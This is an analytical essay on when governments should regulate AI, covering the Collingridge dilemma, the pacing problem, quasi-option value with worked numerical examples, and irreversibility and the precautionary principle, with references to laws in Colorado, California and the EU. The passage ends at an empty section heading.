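# When to Make AI Policy: Acting on Imperfect Knowledge or Waiting for Better Information

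## What the choice about timing consists of

AI policy consists of the laws, orders, standards and public spending through which governments steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns which systems to cover, what to require of the companies that build them, and who should check compliance. A separate debate concerns when to act. Governments can write binding rules while they still know little about what the technology will do, or they can wait until they expect to know more, at the risk that fewer good options remain.

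Colorado first acted, then chose to wait. In May 2024 the state enacted a law that requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, with risk management programmes and impact assessments. Legislators then postponed those duties until at least June 2026. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) call the law the signature American one on the subject and say that its practical effect was still unknown almost two years after it passed. People who think Colorado moved too early can point to the postponement, while those who think it moved too late can point to the hiring and credit systems that companies kept using in the meantime.

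The timing question is most acute for technocratic AI policy, which is designed mainly by specialists to fit technical and economic evidence rather than driven by public pressure or an emergency. Political scientists use "technocratic" more broadly. In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) describes technocracy as a form of representation in which voters entrust authority to experts, who work out the general interest by reasoning. He contrasts it with populism, which gives authority to leaders who equate that interest with the will of the people. He argues that both assume society has a single general interest and that both lack the accountability party government provides.

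Writers on AI policy usually mean something more modest, namely rules that need precision and are negotiated with little publicity. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, suggests that safety rules for frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) are of this kind, because a second-best version can do the opposite of what its supporters wanted. He concedes that keeping such work quiet postpones the public's say, but answers that elected officials may try to find a solution during their term and let voters judge their record. This works only if voters can judge it while the rules can still change.

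People can agree on what a rule should say and still disagree about when to adopt it if they expect the technology to develop at different paces. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, accepted that strong evidence supports worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. But he doubted that advocates should have pushed for binding rules in the two years after ChatGPT's release, because the drawbacks of such rules were immediate while the benefits depended on capabilities that did not yet exist. He allowed that his case weakens if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

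### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, a society must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, society lacks that knowledge, and by the time it arrives, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

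His example was the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, and nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later the harms were plain and the change was hard. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recast the passage as a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Either a society tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or it reacts to the consequences as they unfold.
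2. If it predicts, it fails, because early predictions are unreliable.
3. If it reacts, it fails, because the developed technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt at control fails either way.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Collingridge gave specific reasons for the rigidity in the third line. The best known is entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the new one until changing it means changing all of them. A city laid out for cars cannot restrict cars without also rethinking its buses and housing. Genus and Stirling list further causes that later writers tend to leave out. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options, since rivals try to go faster along one path and stop looking for others. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Trump administration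 as focusing its energy on winning a global AI race, particularly against China, which looks like this pressure acting on a government. Scale also contributes to rigidity. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure can make a technology cheap to run if the original choice was right, but very slow to change if it was wrong.

He also described what he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast generous growth in, say, demand for electricity and build enough supply to meet it, just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right to build.

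Another item on his list is dogmatism, which Collingridge thought shields a technology from criticism. He blamed scientific experts in particular, whom he found too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that commission their work. People now cite him in support of early intervention by experts, but Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that he argued against technocratic decision-making later in the same book.

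Critics have challenged the first two premises. Croy argues that early prediction and late reaction are not the only options, because most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor too entrenched to change, and prediction improves by degrees. Nobody in 1990 could foresee every effect of the electric car, but a forecaster could predict its effects far better than anyone could have predicted those of the car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, disputes the second premise. A new technology can do harm through an old mechanism, such as a pollutant whose chemistry scientists already understand, and regulators have a good record with such risks. Their record is worse where the mechanism is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities.

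AI as a whole closely fits that last description, but particular AI risks may not. CSIS found that the American state bills on frontier models cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that most also cover loss of human control over AI. Specialists have studied these weapons for decades, while loss of control has a much shorter record of study. The dilemma can therefore be mild for one measure and severe for another, even when both apply to the same model. The stage of development also varies. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge never specified what counts as "early" or "late", and no single answer would work for AI, because it is already late for software that screens job applicants but early for systems that no one has built.

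Collingridge's own solution was to stop relying on prediction and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If a corrigible decision turns out to be a mistake, people can discover it quickly, and both discovering and correcting it involve little expense. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) therefore interprets him as an advocate of governance that adapts to new evidence. The idea applies to laws as well as machines, so a statute that is hard to amend is not corrigible either.

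Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that people cannot estimate the cost of protecting against a harm they cannot predict. For example, nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring smog if nobody could foresee it. This is a strong objection to requiring corrigibility in every decision, but it does not apply to the weaker advice, which Croy accepts, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to reverse.

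### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Adam Thierer (2018), a critic of precautionary regulation, takes his definition in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* from a 2009 book by Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer attributes the problem to computing power that keeps expanding what is possible, people who absorb new tools quickly and expect better ones, and governments that have become worse at adapting. He calls the Collingridge dilemma "simply a restatement" of the pacing problem, with more stress on social causes and a built-in preference for early control.

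The pacing problem and the knowledge problem can occur separately. If the legislature of 1908 could have passed any law overnight, it would have had no pacing problem, but it still would not have known that lead in petrol was going to matter. A slow legislature with perfect foresight would have no knowledge problem, but its statute might arrive after the technology had moved on. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) keeps the two problems apart and treats slow law as something that compounds the uncertainty. *The Moral Check* (2026) loses the distinction by presenting the lag itself as the Collingridge dilemma. Thierer has a stronger case about the preference for early control, which many people who invoke the dilemma do share, though Collingridge himself advised making decisions that could be corrected later.

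Slowness and ignorance call for different remedies. A government that is too slow can delegate the writing of rules to an agency or rely on soft law, meaning codes and standards without legal force. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* recommends soft law for AI on the ground that waiting for legislation is neither reasonable nor responsible. But in the survey behind that recommendation, about two-thirds of the soft-law programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Speed alone also does not remedy ignorance, so a faster regulator can write the wrong rule sooner, though it can also repeal it sooner.

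### Five choices in place of two

Public debate usually offers two positions, regulate or wait. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, add a third, which is to prepare to regulate. For any particular measure it helps to separate five:

- Bind now: SB 53, a California law of 2025, obliges frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.
- Bind provisionally, with an end date: a House draft of June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported.
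- Bind conditionally, with a duty that starts only when a stated trigger occurs: the EU's extra duties for the most powerful models begin when a model crosses a compute threshold (a cut-off based on the computation used to train it) or when regulators designate it.
- Prepare without binding: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release.
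- Do nothing: eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

A single statute can combine several of these options, so whether a state acted or waited depends on the measure. California's SB 53 imposed binding requirements on safety frameworks at once, but on audits it requires developers only to disclose whether they used an auditor. Legislators had added compulsory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 and removed them before final passage. Illinois later made such audits mandatory in its own bill, SB 315.

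Preparing and doing nothing are the easiest options to confuse because neither places a duty on companies. But after two years of preparation, a government has people who know how to test a model. If it does nothing in that time, it has the same staff as before and faces a larger industry with an interest in avoiding regulation.

### What "waiting" can mean

Officials who say it is too soon to legislate may be waiting for different things, one of which is evidence. The policy analyst Dean Ball holds that regulators should let a problem take shape first, because early rules set a course that is hard to change and could bring about the outcomes they were meant to prevent. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview, Ball opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI bill, but supports SB 53, which is less demanding. Ball's argument is that a rule written later will be better because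 the people writing it will know more. Only arguments of this kind can draw support from option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open when better information may arrive.

Waiting for agreement is different from waiting for evidence, because new evidence sometimes produces agreement but need not. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive in September 2026, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. Bias in automated decisions, the subject Colorado took up, is an example of a dispute that evidence may not settle. Curl and Rozenshtein write that policymakers and technologists have known about the problem for nearly a decade, and that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. Better data can show which definitions a hiring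 system violates, but not which one a legislature should adopt.

A government may also be waiting until it has the staff, legal powers and procedures to enforce a rule. Winter and Bullock stress that this capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may not be ready when it does. Building capacity requires money and hiring, so a government that cites its own unreadiness but provides no funding and hires no one is choosing not to act.

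Timing may also depend on political support. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected a brief opportunity to pass legislation right after the November 2026 midterm elections, followed by chaos once the primaries began. Elections determine that schedule, so new research findings would not change it.

In practice, the motives for waiting overlap. Leicht argued in 2024 that advocates might have done better to hold back until the risks were more tangible. He was thinking about persuasion at least as much as knowledge, since a visible accident wins votes even if it teaches specialists nothing new. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would end the wait. A legislator who says "we do not know enough yet" should be able to name a finding that would change the bill or the vote. If no finding would, there may still be a good reason for delay, but it has to be political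 or administrative.

### The record to December 2026

Most of this chronology comes from CSIS. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors. In 2025 Congress debated and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and that September Newsom signed the lighter SB 53. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly explored government review of such models before release. According to CSIS, the resulting June 2026 order created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. By December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

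## What waiting is worth: option value and the value of information

The case for waiting for evidence rests on option value. Economists worked out how to calculate it in the 1970s while studying wild land.

### Wild land and a ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and the planner may learn more about the value of the undeveloped land before the later decision. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road through the public forests around Paris. In both cases, a planner who treats the average outcome as certain builds too readily.

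Suppose a wild valley will prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds, while a developed valley is worth 60. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who must decide today develops it and gets 60. A planner who leaves the valley alone, learns its worth and then decides gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half. That averages 80, so the chance to learn before deciding is worth 20.

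Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the general version. Write B(0) for the future benefit of land left wild and B(1) for that of developed land, both uncertain today, and E for an average over the possibilities. A planner who holds off but learns nothing gets the larger of the two averages, max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}. A planner who holds off and learns picks the better use in each case, and so gets E[max{B(0), B(1)}] on average. The difference is the quasi-option value:

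QOV = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The prospect of learning more never has negative value, because a planner can ignore useless information. It adds value only to waiting, since a planner who develops at once has nothing left to decide.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, from which breeders hoped to produce a perennial crop. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for developing the land and less than $0.8 billion for preserving it. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

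Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive. The economist A. Myrick Freeman doubted that the value was always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had themselves written that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and that a planner should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs in the usual way.

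### The base example

Suppose a technology is harmful with probability p = 0.2. If it is, the total harm is H = 100, of which h = 20 occurs irreversibly while the government waits. A rule costs C = 10, whether the government adopts it now or later, and prevents all harm that has not yet occurred. If the technology is harmless, the 10 is wasted.

| Choice | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
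|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 20 + 10 = 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, act anyway | 20 + 10 = 30 | 10 | 14 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The quasi-option value is 14 − 6 = 8. It comes entirely from the 80% of cases in which the rule would have been unnecessary, where the government saves 10. The expected harm during the wait is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the net gain from waiting is 8 − 4 = 4. This equals the difference between acting now (10) and waiting to learn (6). In general, waiting for a conclusive answer is better than acting now when (1 − p)C is greater than ph.

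An answer may fail to arrive in time. If it arrives with probability q, waiting costs 6q + 14(1 − q), which is less than 10 only when q is above 0.5. The more harm falls during the wait, the more certain the answer has to be:

| Harm during the wait (h) | Net gain if the answer is certain | Chance of an answer needed for waiting to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 |
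| 30 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 |

At h = 40 the two choices tie even if the government is sure to learn the truth, and beyond that it should act.

Total harm, H, does not appear in the condition for waiting if waiting is certain to reveal the truth and the rule then prevents all remaining harm. A catastrophe of 1,000 then gives no more reason to hurry than one of 100, as long as the same 20 falls during the wait. This holds only for perfect information. Suppose instead that waiting yields a test that misses one harmful technology in ten and raises a false alarm over one harmless technology in five. With H at 100, the expected loss from waiting is then 9, so the net gain shrinks from 4 to 1. With H at 1,000, the test is useless because the government would adopt the 10-point rule whatever the result. Even a reassuring result would leave about a 3% chance of losing another 980, an expected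 loss of about 30. The government would therefore do better to adopt the rule at once. People who argue for early action on catastrophic risks have a stronger case when they cite the poor quality of the available tests than when they cite only the size of the catastrophe.

Whether to wait also depends on the measure. Suppose a weaker rule costs 1 and stops only half of the harm. If we count only the harm this rule could prevent, adopting it now costs 1, while waiting to learn has an expected cost of 0.2 × (10 + 1) = 2.2. The government should therefore adopt the weak rule now, even though it should wait on the strong one. It can also combine the two by adopting the weak rule now and keeping the strong one in reserve. It then pays 1 for certain, plus a 20% chance of 10 in harm and 10 for the strong rule, for an expected total of 5, compared with 6 if it waits with nothing in place.

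### What a study is worth

OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that quasi-option value differs from the ordinary value of information. Quasi-option value is what information is worth to someone who has already kept the choice open. The ordinary value of information compares the best plan with learning to the best plan without it, and the best plan without learning may be to act at once.

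In the base example, a government that could act today at a cost of 10 should pay at most 4 for a study that will settle the question by the end of the wait. If the legislature won't act this year in any case, the alternative to the study is waiting without new information, at a cost of 14, so the study is worth 8. Political deadlock therefore raises the value of research. An answer today would cut the expected cost from 6 with the later study to 2, because the government would adopt the rule only if it were needed and no harm would occur in the meantime. Getting the answer before the wait rather than after it is therefore worth another 4.

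In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann proposed measuring the value by asking a planner how much he or she would pay for information due before the later decision, assuming the planner has not already closed off a choice by acting. They conceded that the question is complex, and noted that it is meant for a sophisticated official rather than a member of the public. They also warned that the amount planners say they would pay for the information might differ from the amount they say they would accept to go without it.

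### Why it is not risk aversion

"Option value" also has an older meaning. Burton Weisbrod introduced the term in 1964 for an amount beyond the expected value of consuming a good, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) recounts in *Quasi-Option Value*. Later economists traced that amount to risk aversion, since people who dislike uncertainty will pay extra to be sure that, say, a park is still there if they want to visit it.

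The value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified does not depend on risk aversion. The figures in the base example are plain averages, which is how a government indifferent to risk would compare its options. Risk aversion would weaken the case for waiting in that example. Acting now brings a certain loss of 10, while waiting brings a four-in-five chance of no loss and a one-in-five chance of losing 30. A government that gave disproportionate weight to large losses might well prefer the certain loss. If it squared each loss before averaging, for instance, acting now would score 100 and waiting 180. A risk-averse official and a risk-neutral one can therefore disagree about timing while accepting the same facts.

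### Real options

Business economists drew a related idea from finance. A firm that can build a factory this year or next holds something like a stock option, a right to invest without a duty to. Pindyck, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that firms can delay most investments but cannot recover the money once they spend it. McDonald and Siegel's simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* showed that waiting until a project's benefits were twice its cost could be best, even under fairly ordinary assumptions.

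Dixit and Pindyck brought this work to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their option value is the difference between the best a decision-maker can do when free to act now or wait and learn, and the best they can do when the choice is now or never. In the base example, the best now-or-never choice is to act at once, at a cost of 10. The freedom to wait lowers the cost to 6, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 4, half the quasi-option value.

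Fisher argued in 2000 that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate refuted him in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005) by splitting the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the gain or loss from postponing without learning anything. In this example, the quasi-option value is 8, and postponing without learning gives a loss of 4 because it costs 14 instead of 10.

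The difference matters when someone uses the figures to decide. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that a positive Dixit–Pindyck value is enough to justify postponement, but a positive quasi-option value is not. Traeger adds the quasi-option value to the "simple option value", which is the gain from being able to act later, without learning anything, over never acting. In the base example, the simple option value is 20 − 14 = 6, and adding the quasi-option value of 8 gives 14. This exceeds the 20 − 10 = 10 that the government would gain by acting now instead of never, so waiting is better. An analyst who reported only that "the option value of waiting is 8" would leave out the harm done in the meantime.

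Delay can have a downside even if nothing is damaged, because people generally prefer benefits sooner. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Waiting to learn the return always has some value, but it is better than investing immediately only if a benefit one period from now is worth more than two-thirds of the same benefit today.

### From investments to statutes

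The legal scholars Parisi, Fon and Ghei applied this reasoning to legislation in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004). They treated a new law as an investment with an uncertain outcome, which a legislature can usually postpone but whose cost it cannot recover if the law fails. According to Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the model favours delay when the cost of making the law is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law's value grows with time, and its immediate benefits are small.

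Those circumstances describe some AI measures much better than others. A detailed licensing scheme for systems not yet built would fit them, because it takes a lot of work to draft and would do little in its first year. A duty to report serious accidents fits badly, because it takes comparatively little work to write and is useful from the start. Parisi, Fon and Ghei also extended their model to politicians with their own preferences about when benefits arrive, and to laws that generate information once they are in force, for which the case for delay is weaker.

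The cost of a rule includes the cost to those who must comply with it. Bieri (2014) gives the example of a firm that installs a smoke scrubber this year and so gives up the chance to decide next year, with better information, that it does not need one. He counts this loss as a hidden cost of the precaution, which courts should consider when they decide how much care the law demands. In the base example, the 10 includes costs of this kind as well as the government's own. If repeal could recover any of the 10, acting now would be more attractive.

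Fagan and Khan studied laws meant to prevent a crisis, and their results tend to favor acting earlier. In their model, a crisis may arrive before the law does, and the chance of one rises over time. Citizens can also take precautions that make the law more effective, but they invest less the later they expect it to come. If a government promises a sea wall soon, residents have a reason to stay and reinforce their houses. If it promises one in the distant future, they may not bother. The best date for the law is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens did not respond. Fagan and Khan accept that moving early carries risks, since a government may put the wall in the wrong place or find that it did not need one. They also assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome, which is more plausible for residents facing a flood than for an AI company facing an audit.

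### When waiting pays

The base example favours waiting because information arrives, it comes in time, it can change the decision, and little is lost by waiting for it. Any of these four conditions can fail in a case that at first looks suitable for waiting.

Information does not arrive just because time passes. Fisher and Hanemann noted in 1985 that somebody usually has to spend money to get it, and that some facts emerge only through use, as an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Waiting reveals little about risks that give little warning. Suppose a technology, if harmful, has only a one in ten chance of causing a visible accident during the wait. If no accident occurs, the estimated chance of harm falls from 20% to about 18%. The expected harm still to come is about 15, well above the rule's cost of 10, so the government adopts the rule anyway and has gained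 almost nothing from the wait.

If a government waits and gets no answer, it faces the same choice again. In the base example, a second wait is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer in the new period is again above 0.5, and the first failure is a reason to think that chance is lower. Harm also accumulates at up to 20 a period. After three waits without an answer, at most 40 remains to be prevented, and a 20% chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 8, which is less than the cost of the rule. A government that had still learned nothing would then be right to drop the proposed rule, although it would have been right to adopt it at the start.

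Even excellent research may not change a decision. Suppose scientists use the wait to test how much a chatbot helps novices with dangerous biology, and their results will move the estimated probability of harm either down to 0.15 or up to 0.3. With 80 of harm left to prevent, the expected loss is either 12 or 24. Both exceed 10, so the government adopts the rule either way. The study may be valuable for other purposes, such as designing the rule, but it could not justify the delay.

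Waiting affects some groups more than others. Colorado's postponement of its law on algorithmic discrimination spared developers the cost of compliance for a time. But if some of the hiring systems in use were biased, the applicants they turned down lost jobs that no later law will give back. The base example combines one figure for harm with one for cost, so the total loss from waiting can look small even when nearly all of it falls on a small group. The bankruptcy judge has a similar problem. Baird and Morrison write in *Optimal Timing and Legal Decisionmaking* that a decision made too soon may lack information, and one made too late may lose opportunities for good. A judge who keeps a failing company open to see whether it recovers may be spending its creditors' money.

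### What the example leaves out

The probability of harm is given in the base example, but for a new technology there is no record of past trials from which to estimate it. Even so, if the truth is sure to arrive in time, waiting beats acting now for any probability below one-third, so people who put the risk at 15% and at 30% can agree to wait. They may disagree if the answer might not arrive in time, because waiting pays at 15% if the chance of an answer is above about 0.35, but at 30% that chance has to be above about 0.86. A forecast that research has "a good chance" of settling the question would persuade the first person to wait but not the second.

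Learning is also gradual in practice. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a planner who can make a single, permanent cut in pollution at a cost that can't be recovered. The damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates at random around a trend, and the planner does not know whether the trend is up or down. The planner watches the damage and should act once confidence in an upward trend passes a threshold. Larger random fluctuations delay the cut on average, as in the older models, while making both possible trends steeper brings it forward. More uncertainty can therefore favour either waiting or acting sooner, depending on what is uncertain.

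The example also offers only a full rule or none, but real rules can be more or less strict. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need to change when development can be partial. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) reviews research on the related question of whether to cut emissions more today if knowledge of the climate will improve. Economists have found some effects that favor cutting more and others that favor cutting less, so the answer depends on exactly what people value.

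The example also leaves out how companies and other governments behave. Real companies can see a rule coming, and if they rush products to market before it arrives, the harm during the wait rises. In the base example, waiting loses its advantage once that harm doubles. If two governments are waiting for the same answer, each would prefer the other to pay for the study, which lowers the chance that either learns the answer in time.

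A calculation of harm and cost leaves out politicians' own reasons for choosing when to act. *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (Gibbs and Shaver, 2026) models a politician who decides whether and when to carry out a policy before an election. Voters see the timing but cannot judge the policy's quality unless it visibly succeeds, so the timing affects what they conclude about the politician's competence.

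Most important, the example assumes that a government that learns of a danger will then act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from management research that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the right to act later is credible. A legislature can act later only if it finds a majority. Suppose the government is certain to learn the truth, but a rule might then fail to pass, in which case all the remaining 80 of harm would occur. Waiting then beats a rule that could pass today only if the chance of passing it later is above about 71%.

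## Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

In regulation, irreversibility can favour either acting early or waiting. In the base example, the 20 of harm that a dangerous technology does while the government waits is permanent, which is a reason to act early. The 10 that a government spends on a rule it did not need is also permanent, which is a reason to wait. Arrow, Fisher and Henry wrote about valleys and forests, where building was the only irreversible step, so in their work irreversibility always favoured caution.

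Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, set out both effects for pollution. The first is the cost Bieri described, of paying for a scrubber before knowing whether the plant needs one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves this cost out, which makes the rule look better than it is. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that waits also gives up something it cannot recover. Pindyck calls this the "sunk benefit" of early action, and leaving it out makes the rule look worse than it is.

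### When each effect dominates

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a worked example. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will change for good to either $10 or $30, with equal odds. By the standard calculation, acting now brings a net benefit of $500 million. But waiting ten years, and then adopting the policy only if the damage is $30, is better still by $87 million. Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

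| Assumptions | Gain from waiting over acting now |
|---|---|
| Original example, in which the pollutant decays at 2% a year | $87 million |
| The pollutant decays at 1% a year | −$162 million |
| The damage will be $0 or $40, not $10 or $30 | $506 million |
| Both of these changes | $341 million |
| Original example, but repeal recovers 90% of the policy's cost | −$98 million |

Wider uncertainty favours waiting here because the average damage stays at $20. By waiting, a government avoids the regret of having acted if the damage turns out to be low, and that regret is greater at $0 than at $10. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It does not apply to every new fear about a technology, because evidence that makes the worst case worse without improving the best case also raises the average, which favours acting sooner.

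In Pindyck's 1998 paper, the government can adopt an emissions policy at any date, and the damage from each ton fluctuates. Under a standard calculation, the government would adopt the policy once the damage reached $16 a ton. With fluctuations of 20% a year it should wait until $32, and with 40% until about $60. More uncertainty always means more delay in these models, because adopting the policy commits society to all of its future costs, while a month's delay adds only one more month of emissions to a large stock. Pindyck concedes that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme. The assumption that a short delay does little harm is also doubtful for AI, because a month without rules could include the one release or accident that mattered.

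Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied how these two effects oppose each other when a government expects to learn more. According to Pindyck, an earlier model of Kolstad's gave a clear answer only when none of the cost was sunk. In that case, the faster the learning, the lower emissions should be today. Once part of the cost was sunk, faster learning could either lower or raise the amount that should be emitted today.

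Many economists had taken the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry to mean that expected learning calls for deeper cuts now. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet either of the general conditions Larry Epstein derived in 1980 for determining whether expected learning should raise or lower action today. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information reduced the optimal cuts today. Although greenhouse gases last a long time, a government that gets bad news in twenty years can still cut steeply then, and its earlier emissions constrain it only if even the steepest cut would be too little. Fisher and Narain (2003) likewise found that sunk equipment affected the best level of early investment more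 than the persistence of the gases did.

De Lara sets out a condition that applies to AI, although the climate results themselves do not carry over directly. If a larger first step makes later information less useful, expecting to learn more is a reason to take a smaller one. This can favour holding back a product, because a developer that has published a model can do little if it later learns the model is dangerous. It can also favour holding back a rule, because learning that the rule was unnecessary is of little use to a company that has already redesigned its product to comply.

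### Irreversible, costly to undo, and serious

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The term is useful in deciding when to act only if it has a narrower meaning, such as the degree to which people cannot later undo a step or its consequences at acceptable cost.

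The severity of a harm is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. A software error that froze a country's payment system for a day would be serious, but engineers could restore the system. A chatbot that leaks one patient's medical history does little damage to society, but the harm is irreversible because nobody can make strangers forget what they read. The harm from a biased hiring system is expensive to undo, and its owner can replace the system and compensate the applicants, but not for everything they lost. Where repair is possible, the harm from waiting is the cost of the repair plus whatever people go without in the meantime, which may be much less than we would expect from the original damage.

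Sunstein finds two ideas behind environmentalists' use of the word "irreversible". The first is option value, which justifies spending more now to stay flexible, and which he thinks fits climate change best. The second is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything that could replace them. He argues that a difference in kind should shape how people think about a problem but doesn't imply any particular policy. Warnings about irreversible harm from AI often mix the two ideas. For example, the worry that people will lose the habit of writing for themselves is largely about a loss that differs in kind, so calculating option value won't settle how much to spend on preventing it.

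### The precautionary principle

Some of the best-known versions of the precautionary principle refer to irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Sunstein quotes, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". This version rules out unsettled science as a reason for delay but still lets a government compare costs. A government that chose to wait in the base example would comply with it, because its reason would be that waiting costs 6 and acting costs 10.

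In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires precautions against any possible harm, whatever they cost, until the promoters of an activity show that it is safe. Sunstein objects in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so anyone who tried to be cautious about everything would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, an AI system that reads medical scans may miss tumours, but banning it may leave other tumours undetected, so the strong principle would forbid both the system and the ban.

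Defenders of precaution answer that the risks are not always equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy instead of drilling some offshore oil wells, which avoids a possible catastrophe at no appreciable risk. This argument works when a safe substitute is available, but it is weaker for AI, because the people who would go without a useful system often have no equally good alternative.

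Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, therefore proposed two narrower principles. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing them later. Where a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. The second principle can be defended against the objection that regulation also creates risks. A country that regulates too much loses income but can usually change course, whereas it may not recover from a large enough disaster.

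This answer is persuasive only if the rule reduces the risk. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 justifies spending up to 10 on a rule that eliminates the risk, but only up to 5 on one that halves it. The rule may also carry a catastrophic risk of its own, for instance if it delays research that would have stopped a pandemic.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) looked for an economic basis for the precautionary principle and asked when the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention. According to De Lara's summary, their answer depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

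### When a rule's cost is recoverable

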